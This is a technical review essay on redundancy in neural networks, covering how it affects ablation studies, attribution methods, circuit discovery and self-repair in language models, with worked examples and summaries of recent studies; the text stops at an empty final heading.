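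The researchers' explanation is that many dimensions make performance worse. In E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions slightly improved the average classification score. If so, random removal would discard harmful dimensions along with useful ones. But removing a single dimension usually changed the score by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the effect may depend on which other dimensions are present.

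Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the final hidden state in two language models that generate text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They removed the first or the last half, not a random half. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama's score fell from 68.1% to about 58%, and Qwen's from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, Llama's score fell from 76.4% to about 1%, and Qwen's from 76.6% to 4.5% or 1.1%, depending on the half removed.

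The length of the answers may explain part of this contrast. If the removal spoils one token in 50, a 150-token solution has about a 5% chance of containing no spoiled tokens. A multiple-choice question gives far fewer chances for error.

On a third benchmark, SQuAD-v2, both models scored exactly 50.07 after losing either half of the final state. About half of the benchmark's questions have no answer, so the models may have got this score by giving no answer to any question. Llama's small drop, from 51.87 to 50.07, may therefore not show that it can lose half the final state with little harm.

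The number of dimensions a task needs is only loosely related to intrinsic dimension. Doimo and colleagues describe the intrinsic dimension as a lower bound on the number of neurons a chunk needs to match the accuracy of the whole layer. That bound is reasonable for describing everything the layer represents, but classification may need only part of that information. To tell odd digits from even ones, a single neuron that was active only for odd digits would be enough, although the intrinsic dimension was 2.

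Results for text embeddings also conflict with the stronger claim. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened the 3,584-dimensional embeddings of the gte-Qwen2 model. Classification performance hardly dropped when they kept only eight dimensions, even though the embeddings' intrinsic dimension was about 22. The comparison is not exact, because they estimated the intrinsic dimension on Wikipedia texts rather than the texts to be classified. Embeddings for clustering had a lower intrinsic dimension, about 11, but shortening them hurt performance more.

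Tsukagoshi and Sasano mostly kept the first dimensions, but their findings were the same when they kept random ones. Retrieval needed more dimensions than classification. With 512 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points on retrieval. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reduced both the number of dimensions and the precision of each value, and also found retrieval the most sensitive to the reduction.

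Embeddings can tolerate shortening without being trained for it. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained so that the first dimensions could work on their own. The models without this training usually did better until about 80% of the dimensions were removed. They call their method random truncation, but they always removed the last dimensions.

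### Can a weight penalty both copy and concentrate?

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with weight decay, which suggests that a penalty fills a layer with copies. Dixit and colleagues found that L1 and L2 penalties concentrate contributions in a few neurons of a digit classifier, which suggests instead that a penalty leaves most of the layer idle.

Both can be true of the same layer. Suppose 160 of its 200 neurons are idle, 20 hold copies of signal A and 20 hold copies of signal B, and the task needs one copy of each. Removing the top 40 contributors destroys performance, while removing the other 160 has no effect, much as in Dixit and colleagues' regularized networks. The index of distributed computation is only

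$$\frac{\log 40}{\log 200}\approx 0.70$$

Every active neuron has 19 exact copies, so a random 40 of the 200 neurons can do the task about 98% of the time. Removing neurons in order of contribution removes all the copies of a neuron together, while random removal usually leaves some copies of each active neuron.

A simple calculation shows how an L2 penalty could allow this. Consider a ReLU neuron with a positive incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$. Its effect on the output depends only on the product $ab$. For a given product, the L2 penalty $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and is then $2|ab|$. If we divide the neuron's work between $m$ copies, each has the product $ab/m$, and the total penalty is

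$$m\cdot\frac{2|ab|}{m}=2|ab|$$

Each additional feature increases the L2 penalty, but copying a feature across more neurons does not. The penalty can therefore reduce the number of different features without reducing the number of neurons that carry each one.

Under L1, by contrast, the smallest penalty is $2\sqrt{|ab|}$ for one neuron and $2\sqrt{m|ab|}$ for $m$ copies, so the penalty increases with the number of copies. This agrees with Dixit and colleagues' finding that removing the top contributors did more damage under L1 than under L2. Doimo and colleagues used weight decay, so their results give no reason to expect copies under L1. The calculation covers only one simple type of neuron, and the deep networks in their experiments are more complicated.

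Even in a layer with clones, there must be a limit to how concentrated the task is. A random 100 of the 512 neurons in the CIFAR-10 layer include, on average, only about eight of any particular 40. If the task used only 40 of the neurons, about eight of those would usually have to be enough. The results therefore allow for idle neurons, but not for a task that uses only 40 neurons and needs every one of them.

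The networks also differ in ways that could matter. Dixit and colleagues studied a single hidden layer of up to 200 neurons, which has to extract features directly from the pixels, whereas Doimo and colleagues studied the last of several hidden layers, which receives features that earlier layers have extracted. Doimo and colleagues' digit network is the closest match to Dixit's, but it had four hidden layers of 512 neurons each, only had to distinguish odd digits from even ones, and received each image as ten numbers instead of hundreds of pixels.

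The results for unregularized networks are easier to reconcile. Doimo and colleagues' criteria for clones are strict, so a layer can fail them and still have some redundancy. Dixit and colleagues' unregularized layer may be an example, since it still partly worked without its top 40 neurons.

Removing neurons at random from Dixit and colleagues' L2 networks would test whether the active neurons are copies of one another. Removing a random half of the 200 neurons would leave about 20 of the top 40. If accuracy stayed high, the top 40 would include spare copies. If it fell sharply, many of them would probably be doing different parts of the task.

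## How redundancy distorts attribution

Redundancy protects a network against damage, but it makes it harder to work out how much any one unit contributes. When two sets of units can each do a task, standard attribution methods give different scores for the same network, and some give every unit a score of zero.

### Two groups that can each do the task

In the example from Hintze and Adami, a group of three nodes ($t_1, t_2, t_3$) and a group of two ($u_1, u_2$) each relay all the information. Suppose the task succeeds whenever at least one group is complete.

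Removing any one unit changes nothing, because the other group is still complete. Keeping one unit and removing the other four leaves no complete group, so the task fails whichever unit we keep. By both tests, all five units look useless, although the task fails when all five are removed.

The result of greedy removal depends on which of the five units it removes first. If the search removes $t_1$ first, it can no longer drop $u_1$ or $u_2$, so it drops $t_2$ and $t_3$ and returns the group of two. If it removes $u_1$ first, it returns the group of three. When the search breaks ties at random, the first unit removed is from the group of three with probability 3/5, so the search returns the group of two in 60% of runs and the group of three in 40%.

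Hintze and Adami suggest letting the search branch whenever several different removals cause no loss, which would find both groups here. They did not try this because it would take much longer and they did not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. But many informative nodes in their own ordinary digit network appeared to be redundant, which is a reason to doubt that expectation.

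Shapley values do give every unit some credit. In each order of adding the units, the credit goes to the unit that completes a group first. The group containing the fifth and last unit cannot be the first to be complete. That last unit is one of the three in 3/5 of orders, so the group of two is complete first in 3/5 of orders and the group of three in 2/5. Dividing each share equally within the group gives

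$$\phi_u = \frac12\cdot\frac35 = \frac{3}{10}, \qquad \phi_t = \frac13\cdot\frac25 = \frac{2}{15}$$

The two units score higher because a smaller group tends to be complete sooner in a random order, not because the intact network relies on them more. Removing either the two top-ranked units or the three low-ranked units has no effect. Removing one unit from each group breaks the task, and there are $3\times2=6$ such pairs.

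| Method | Each of the three | Each of the two | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit | 0 | 0 | The loss if only this unit fails |
| Keep one unit | 0 | 0 | What the unit can do alone |
| Greedy removal | Kept in 40% of runs | Kept in 60% of runs | How often one kind of search selects the unit |
| Shapley value | 2/15 | 3/10 | The unit's share of the credit over all orders |
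| Pairs that break the task | In 2 of 6 | In 3 of 6 | How many other units would become necessary if this one failed |

### A saturated output

Units can also hide each other's effects when they add to an output that has a limit. Suppose the output is

$$y=\min(1,\ a+b), \qquad a=b=1$$

The two units sum to 2, but the output can't go above 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 1, so ablating one unit at a time gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both, because a small change in either unit still leaves the sum well above 1.

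The Shapley value of each unit is one half. The first unit we add raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, and each unit comes first in half the orders. Integrated gradients also gives one half. This method raises all the activations together from a baseline, here zero, and adds up the gradient along the way. The output rises only until both units reach one half, so the score of $a$ is

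$$a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}(sa,\,sb)\,ds = \int_0^{1/2} 1\,ds = \frac12$$

The two methods agree here because the units are identical. With $a=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$, the Shapley values are $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$, while integrated gradients gives $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. Both methods also depend on the baseline. If ablation set each unit to an average activation of one half instead of zero, the output would stay at 1 with both units ablated, and every method would give both units zero.

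A score of one half does not mean that losing the unit would halve the output. To see what it leaves open, compare the saturated output with two others, one that averages the units and one that multiplies them:

| Test, with $a=b=1$ | $\min(1,a+b)$: either is enough | $\tfrac12(a+b)$: they add | $ab$: both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one unit | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | ½ | 1 |
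| Gain from restoring one unit, with both at zero | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Loss from removing both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Single ablation measures the effect of removing one unit while the others remain, and the gradient measures the effect of a small change. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the units' joint output among them. With two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of the loss from removing it when the other is present and the gain from restoring it when the other is absent. That average is the same in all three columns, although the loss and gain differ from column to column.

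### Noising and denoising

In circuit research, noising means corrupting a unit in a clean run, and denoising means restoring a unit in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model might have two attention heads that each pass on the landmark's name, either of which is enough to produce "Rome". The corrupted prompt, "The building is in", names no landmark. Noising, which corrupts one head at a time in the clean run, misses both heads because the model still answers "Rome". Denoising, which restores one head at a time in the corrupted run, detects both because either one brings back "Rome".

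If nothing else differs between the runs, both tests put the model in the same state, with one head clean and the other corrupted. Noising shows no loss relative to the clean run, and denoising shows a full recovery relative to the corrupted run.

Denoising can also miss units that a task uses. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its restored activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Showing that restoring some units recovers the output is therefore a weaker claim than showing that those units are sufficient with every other unit ablated.

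Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to whole circuits. They sort a component's incoming connections into three types: AND gates, which need every input; OR gates, which need any one; and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The smallest faithful circuit includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, whose removal leaves nothing that can do the task, includes every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

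Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss OR connections. According to Chen and colleagues, a greedy search keeps one connection per OR gate, and the search order determines which. A search that learns which connections to keep also finds only some OR connections, depending on its starting values. Gradient estimates find none, as we would expect from the saturated example.

They propose using both directions. Connections found only by denoising count as OR, those found only by noising count as AND, and those found by both count as ADDER. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including one that requires supplying the right one of two names. Removing a circuit found with both tests did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found with noising alone, though the two were about equally faithful. The circuits found with both tests also varied less between random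 seeds. For the name task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, the average difference between two runs fell by about 90 connections for the learned search, 22 for the greedy search and 5 for the gradient method. The gradient method probably improved least because it had been missing the same OR connections every time.

Chen and colleagues also removed one or two connections at a time. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak confirmation, because they had labelled connections OR when noising did not detect them. The name task gives better evidence, because the connections into an OR gate there almost always came from components with the same function.

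Using both tests together can still fail if they examine one unit at a time. In the example with groups of three and two, neither corrupting nor restoring any single unit changes the output. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, so it does not cover an OR between two groups that each need all their members.

### Several valid circuits for one behaviour

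Ties in a search matter if real networks often have more than one valid circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checked this in networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) searched GPT-2 small for circuits with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but for most pairs, only 50–70% of the connections found in at least one circuit were in both. If the two circuits are the same size, this means they shared between two thirds and about four fifths of each circuit's connections.

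Such differences don't necessarily mean that the circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times.

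Bayat Makou and colleagues found different connections in the circuits they extracted for rare and common tokens, but this did not necessarily mean that the models used two specialized mechanisms. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, the models' internal representations were interchangeable between bands, and repeated extractions within a band differed too. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found the difference.

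In all the Pythia models except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So these circuits are mostly variations on one set, unlike the groups of three and two, which share nothing. How a circuit is tested can hide even this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not only those the search chose. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

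A behaviour can also have several valid circuits without any copies. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves this under the assumption that the output is locally a sum of contributions from individual connections. The number of possible subsets of connections grows so quickly with the size of the model that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same total. For example, if four connections contribute 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the right answer needs a total of 7, then 5 and 2 are enough, and so are 4 and 3.

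Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for separate sets by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, the main character, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba".

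Changing all 12 neurons flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in both Qwen and Llama, and 8 of 10 in Gemma, while changing 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

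These subsets are enough to change an answer, which is much easier than producing the right answer with all other neurons ablated. They also don't have to be copies of each other. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the initial preference is 4, any five neurons reverse it, so many different subsets can do so, including pairs that share no neurons. If it is 7, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight drawn from the 12 must overlap.

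Yavuz's results are consistent with this. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. A subset's effect was also nearly proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the cases above and below it involved different questions. The study is also small, with at most 11 questions per model.

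### Removing units together

Since single removals miss units that can replace each other, the obvious remedy is to remove them together. If $\Delta(S)$ is the loss from removing the set $S$, the interaction of two units, in the form Yavuz uses, is

$$I(i,j)=\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$$

In the two-unit table, this is $1$ when either unit is enough, $0$ when their effects add and $-1$ when both are needed. Joint removal therefore distinguishes the three cases, which Shapley values cannot do.

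Measuring pairwise interactions also recovers the groups in the two-group example. Of the ten pairs, the six that take one unit from each group have an interaction of 1 and the other four have an interaction of 0, so two units with no interaction belong to the same group. But pairs are not always enough. In the six-neuron layer with three copies of each signal, no pair shows an interaction, because it takes three removals to break the task.

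Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested triples in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The units were features from sparse autoencoders. Each of the eight triples had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, in most cases with labels from the same biological pathway, such as cell division. Kendiukhov ablated the features separately and together in 200 cells, and measured the change $d$ in features at layer 17. The ratio of joint to summed effects was

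$$R_{ABC}=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

The ratio is 1.0 by definition for one feature, and was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same pathway. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 290 were about equal to it and 7 were larger. Kendiukhov describes this as zero synergy, and interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that increases as more features are removed.

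The two-unit table suggests a different interpretation. When both units are needed, removing either one causes a loss of 1 and so does removing both, so the ratio of the joint loss to the sum of the separate losses is $1/(1+1)=0.5$. When either unit is enough, the separate losses are zero and the joint loss is 1. If the copies were slightly imperfect, the separate losses would be small but not zero, and the ratio would be far above 1. We would therefore expect a low ratio if the features depended on each other, for example if the feature in layer 0 acted through those in layers 5 and 11, because removing a second feature from such a chain would do little further damage.

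Geneformer may still have a lot of redundancy, but these ratios are not good evidence for it. If anything, having only 7 larger effects suggests that features in the same triple rarely act as backups for one another. Functions that need several features at once would also give a ratio below 1, so the results do not rule them out, although Kendiukhov concludes that they do. The size of the ratio may also partly reflect the measure. Kendiukhov's $d$ is a difference in averages divided by the spread of the data, and such standardized effects do not have to add up even when the underlying changes do.

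### The cost of testing combinations

With $n$ units, there are $n$ single removals, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ subsets in all. The 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B form about 103 million pairs and 491 billion triples. Kendiukhov tested eight triples in 6.5 hours on a laptop, about 49 minutes each. At that rate, testing every triple of the 4,065 active features in Geneformer's layer 5 would take about a million years.

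Researchers therefore have to choose a few units first, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons, but the selection method can also miss redundant units. Yavuz selected neurons by their individual effects and gradient estimates. In the saturated example, each unit scores zero on both measures, so this method would select neither. Denoising would find them, so it is a useful way to choose candidates for joint removal.

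An analyst could also look for interactions in existing data, without running the model again. Dixit and colleagues removed Mixtral's experts in 1,000 random orders, which gave about 256,000 measurements, most of them with many experts missing. The estimates for individual pairs of experts might be noisy, however.

### What to report instead of one ranking

For the groups of three and two, no unit is necessary, there are two minimal sufficient sets, and removing one unit from each set breaks the task. This description is more informative than any ranking of the units. An analyst can rarely list every minimal set in a large network, but repeating the search with different orders or seeds can at least show whether there is more than one and how large the sets are.

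Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select. This worked well in their larger models, but it can fail when units are interchangeable. If a search keeps one of three identical copies at random, each copy appears in only about a third of the runs, and a majority rule discards all three. Reporting how often each unit appears avoids this loss. A circuit combined from several runs needs its own test of faithfulness.

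Yavuz recommends reporting how strongly the intact model prefers its answer, since a weak preference makes many small sets look sufficient. He also recommends a control that replaces the chosen units' activations with those from other questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so although the model needed these neurons, they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

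## Whether compensation after ablation shows spare copies

Ablating a unit in a language model often reduces performance less than the unit's contribution would suggest, because other components make up for part of the drop. This is called self-repair. Self-repair alone doesn't establish redundancy, because a component can make up for part of the drop without being able to do the ablated unit's job.

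Suppose a unit $c$ adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and the score cannot go above 1. Another unit, $r$, could be a duplicate that also adds 1, or a dormant backup that adds 1 only when $c$ is missing. It could also be an opponent that subtracts 70% of whatever $c$ adds, an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

| | Duplicate | Dormant backup | Opponent |
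|---|---|---|---|
| What $r$ adds in the intact network | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| What $r$ adds without $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the intact network | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score without $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score without $r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, removing $c$ costs less than the 1 that $c$ adds. But the opponent cannot replace $c$. It only stops subtracting.

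Joint removal, the remedy for hidden copies, can mislead here because the interaction of $c$ and $r$ (the loss from removing both, minus the two separate losses) is positive in all three cases. It is 1 for the duplicate and the backup, and $0.3-0.3+0.7=0.7$ for the opponent. A better test is to remove $c$ first, then $r$. Removing $r$ then lowers the score by 1 if $r$ is a duplicate or a backup, and leaves it unchanged if $r$ is an opponent.

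Most studies of self-repair measure it in logits. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate how much each component's output directly raises the logit of the right token. This is the component's direct effect, $DE$. Rushing and Nanda define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Two copies that both write straight to the output show no self-repair on this measure. Their effects add up, so removing one lowers the logit by that copy's full direct effect, even if the correct answer still has the highest logit. Self-repair in logits must therefore come from something that changed after the ablation.

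### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these three heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the intact model's logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than for the other name, and that ablating all three name movers changes this difference by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the eight known backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

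Gong and colleagues looked for backups by ablating each of the other 141 heads with the name movers intact and again with them removed, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

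An opposing head that merely stopped acting would rank low in this test, because its effect would shrink. The high ranks are therefore evidence that the backups do more after the name movers are removed. In another experiment, they removed the name movers and held the heads they had found at their original outputs, and the preference for the right name dropped sharply. This confirms that changes in those heads produce the repair, but it doesn't show whether the heads are backups or opponents, because holding an opposing head at its original output would also deepen the loss.

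Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they are not unused until other heads are ablated. They start copying names in these sentences too if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, the earliest one does so, and the later ones respond to a signal that it has been copied.

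Some of the repair in this circuit has a different source. McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that head 7 of layer 10 suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, the prediction is weaker, so this head subtracts less from it.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its activations at the last token with activations from 15 other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

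Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. In the intact model, the late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more in earlier layers, but at layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from weaker erasure. The strongest evidence of compensation in this model therefore mostly reflects weaker erasure, not another layer taking over.

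The experiment also weakened one explanation for backups. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on general text, rather than whole layers on special prompts. For most models they used a million tokens, replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, and examined the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair appeared in the later layers of every model family they tried, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. The logit of the correct token sometimes rose after the ablation.

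Part of the repair involved no other unit at all, but came from the normalization step before the output. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the divisor in this step falls from $S$ to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

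For one head of Pythia-160M, the scaling changed in this direction on about 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Across models, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because repair is hard to measure as a fraction of the direct effect.

They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. After they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token was usually an "erasure neuron", which had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that repaired most also varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron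 was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that compensate for an ablation were already responding to the signal before it was removed. Ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so they varied the signal gradually.

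They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a'-a$. A dose $\lambda$ then sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

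A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner.

Every ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero applies a dose of −2 for the true statement, which is more than a complete reversal, and +2 for the false statement, which exaggerates the original signal. Mean ablation applies a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair with similar activations. In these models it reached 5.1 in either direction.

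In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two core neurons whose signal supports the right verdict. Swapping their activations with those from the partner input reduced the model's total preference for the right verdicts by 52.7% to 56.6%. A swap removes the signal for the right verdict and also inserts the signal for the wrong one, so if the core neurons carried the whole signal, it would reverse the preference, a reduction of 200%. If contributions simply add, the neurons therefore carry about 26–28% of the signal, about half the share that Ahmad and colleagues report. The models still gave the right verdict on average after the swap, so these neurons contribute a lot but are not strictly necessary. The experiment did not test whether they are sufficient.

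The next step was to measure how much each later unit $r$ contributes to the verdict at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

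Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. They call the unit a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the signal fades, and a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

Neuron 7088 of layer 38 in Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", has an average $\text{own}_r$ of about −0.2 and a $\gamma_r$ of about −0.7. The line gives a contribution of −0.9 in the intact model, −0.2 with the core signal removed and +0.5 with it reversed. Removing the signal therefore looks like a repair of 0.7, although the neuron still pushes slightly against the right verdict.

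### How a straight line differs from a switch

Even a unit that looks dormant may be responding linearly. Suppose a unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core signal is gone. It might be a switch that turns on when the signal falls below some level, or it might have a linear response with $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-1$, so that its own support and its opposition to the core cancel out in the intact model. Removing the signal completely gives the same result in both cases, but at a dose of one half the switch contributes either 0 or 1, while the linear unit contributes 0.5.

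Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile with a single sharp switch at a fixed dose. But each point is an average over several hundred pairs of statements, and that average could also be close to a straight line if a unit switched at a different dose for each pair. Testing the lines on individual pairs would be a stronger test.

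Of the 81 later units examined, most of them single neurons, 68 followed the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A unit counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fit it poorly. The line describes the shape only approximately. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses better, as did joining the neighbouring measurements.

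They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's name task, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied had a slope of −0.89. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and the third had a curved response that became straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

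### Limits of the dose law

The main evidence comes from one kind of task, in which the answer is read from a single token. The name task and its circuit were chosen independently, but they add evidence from only ten heads in one small model. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, such as "lie" or "genuine". They did so before running any doses, which guards against picking units that happened to respond. But the sample would miss any backup unit whose weights don't map to readable words, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold in the rest of the network.

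Ahmad and colleagues certify the law only for doses between −1 and 1, the range between a neuron's natural values on the two statements. Beyond that range, most responses level off. Zero ablation often falls outside it, so the law does not reliably predict the effects of zero ablation. They also accept that some units may barely respond in the intact model and activate only after an ablation, and their results do not rule out such backups.

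The law does not replace the normalization effect either. When they swapped a signal, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure for deletion, because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream and swapping a signal does not.

The weights provide some evidence that the response exists before the ablation. The more closely a unit's input weights aligned with the core neurons' output, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the alignment did not predict whether the unit would oppose the signal or pass it on, and it correlated about as well with the unit's effect in the intact model as with its slope.

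### How much repair is released opposition?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of repair separately on the name task. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and did so less after the ablation. Another 0.51 was the net change across all the remaining heads and MLP layers, so it may include both backups and weaker opposition. Normalization accounts for the rest.

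They then removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models and compared how much each repaired. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55 logits, so its preference ended slightly above the original. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the intact model suppresses its own answer, because ablation can release that suppression. It was about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

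On this task, then, strong self-repair in a small model partly reflects strong suppression of the right name, and a larger model does not necessarily have more backup. Gupta and colleagues suggest, based on a correlation, that smaller models need this suppression because their preference for the right name overshoots in the middle layers.

### What to count

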